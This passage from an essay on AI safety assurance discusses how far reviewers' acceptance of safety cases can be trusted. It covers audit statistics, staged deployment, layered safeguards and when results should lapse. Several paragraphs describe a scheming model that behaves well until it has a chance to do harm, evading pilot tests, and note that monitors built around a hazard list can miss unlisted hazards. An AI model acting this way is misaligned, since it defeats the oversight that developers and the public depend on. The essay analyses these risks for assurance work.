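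All of these calculations treat the cases as independent, but cases written from one template are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how conservative confidence changes when an assessor allows for dependence between tests. As the run of successes grows, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, while confidence calculated in the usual way, assuming independence, approaches certainty.

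### When the bound is too high

Often the bound will exceed the limit, and the decision-maker will have no quick way to lower it. They can then reject the case or choose one of three other options short of full acceptance.

Auditors who cannot examine whole cases could examine individual claims. Suppose each case contains 40 claims, and auditors check 60 claims drawn at random from many cases and find none defective. They can then be 95 per cent confident that at most 4.9 per cent of claims are defective. But if defects occur independently at that rate, 86 per cent of cases contain at least one. Not every defect is fatal, so the share of flawed cases may be much lower, but the audit cannot show that. It also cannot find a hazard that a case omits, because there is no claim about the hazard to draw. Partial audits are therefore better for finding bad cases than for confirming that a case is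 sound. It is probably more useful to check the few claims in each case whose failure would leave the main claim unsupported.

Acceptance can be limited or revocable. A company can allow a system a small amount of use, watch what happens and then allow more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly use can expand, with self-driving vehicles as their example. Suppose an assessor is initially 92 per cent sure that the vehicles have no dangerous design fault, and requires a 95 per cent chance that further use will be accident-free. Any period of accident-free use then justifies about five times as much further use. If the assessor is initially only 82 per cent sure, it justifies only an equal amount of further use.

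The relevant measure is the amount of use rather than calendar time. If 1,000 people use an AI model for a month without an incident, an assessor who is 92 per cent sure could allow 5,000 more user-months. That is five months for the same 1,000 people, or a day and a half for 100,000. In one simulation by Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period of justified confidence to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months.

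*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on self-driving vehicles, objects that this approach exposes the public to undue risk, even when engineers believe that the system is probably perfect. It suggests building up confidence in the safety case instead of relying on mileage. The objection is stronger for AI models that might scheme, because the calculation depends on future use being like past use, and a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do harm would pass any pilot. Limited acceptance also helps only if the company can withdraw it, which it can do by switching off a model on its own servers, but not if outsiders have copied the model.

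Instead of treating acceptance as decisive, the decision-maker can assume that the accepted case may well be flawed and ask what would limit the harm. In the earlier example, the tolerable chance of severe harm is 1 in 1,000, and the actual chance is 1 in 10,000 if the case is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. If the chance that the accepted case is flawed could be 25 per cent, other safeguards have to reduce the chance of harm from a flawed case to about 1 in 270. This may be easier than improving the reviewer enough to bring the chance of a flawed case below 9 per cent, which would be necessary without those safeguards.

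British nuclear regulation works partly in this way. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software systems that the regulator assesses usually do not need extreme reliability on their own, because each is one of several different layers of protection. The regulator also asks for two kinds of argument, one about the quality of the engineering and one from independent checks that include statistical testing. For an AI model, the extra layers could be limits on what it can access, or a monitor built by another team. These layers help only if they would still work when the safety case is wrong. If the developer designs a monitor around the safety case's list of hazards, the monitor may miss a hazard that the list omits.

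### When the result expires

A bound applies to a particular reviewer, population of cases and way of submitting them. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would combine regular in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with new reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of what changes fast.

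For trust in accepted safety cases, the result should lapse after any change of reviewer or author that calls for a new planted-flaw test. It should also lapse when:

- a new kind of system or a new training method brings hazards that earlier cases did not have
- someone finds a fatal flaw in an accepted case, or a flaw of a class that the tests left out
- the system becomes more capable or gets many more users, so that a flawed case could do more harm

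A fixed end date is also useful because some of these changes may go unnoticed. A higher chance of harm lowers the limit on acceptable risk without changing the bound. A risk of 8 per cent may have been acceptable for last year's model but far too high for this year's, even if the reviewer is just as good.

After finding a flaw, a company will want to improve the reviewer and restart the count of clean audits from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe the same temptation in software testing, where engineers repair a fault and restart the test. They cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. With the standard prior in their example, one failure raises the required number of tests from 4,602 to 9,229. For the audits, one flawed case raises the number of audits needed to get below 9 per cent from 32 to 51. A company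 that restarts the count after every flaw will eventually get 32 clean audits in a row by luck, much as a flawed case may pass if its authors resubmit it often enough.

### What each measurement contributes

| Measurement | What it establishes | What remains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if an accepted case is flawed | The highest tolerable risk after acceptance | Nobody can say whether a given risk is low enough |
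| Case catch rate on planted flaws, by class | How often the reviewer rejects cases with known kinds of flaw | The reviewer may miss even obvious flaws |
| Catch rate on natural flaws | Whether the planted-flaw result carries over to real cases | The real miss rate may be several times the measured one |
| Share of flaws in unlisted classes | How much of the problem the planted-flaw test leaves out | Even a perfect test score gives no lower limit for the overall catch rate |
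| Specificity | Whether the reviewer accepts sound cases more readily than flawed ones | The reviewer may reject nearly everything, so that an acceptance means nothing |
| Base rate | How many flawed cases reach the reviewer | The same reviewer's acceptances may be mostly sound or mostly flawed |
| Flaws planted in live work, and a log of resubmissions | Whether the measured rates hold in daily use | The reviewer may do well only in tests, and flawed cases may pass on a later attempt |
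| Reference reviews of randomly chosen accepted cases | The risk after acceptance itself, within a margin | The risk depends on several separate estimates, any of which may be wrong |
| Accuracy of the reference reviews | How far to raise the bound from the audit | A clean audit may only mean that the auditors missed the flaws |
| Mechanical checks | That particular calculations and logical steps are correct | Those steps depend on the reviewer's attention |
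| Conditions for expiry | Which cases, and what period, the other figures apply to | People may rely on old results for new reviewers, authors and systems |
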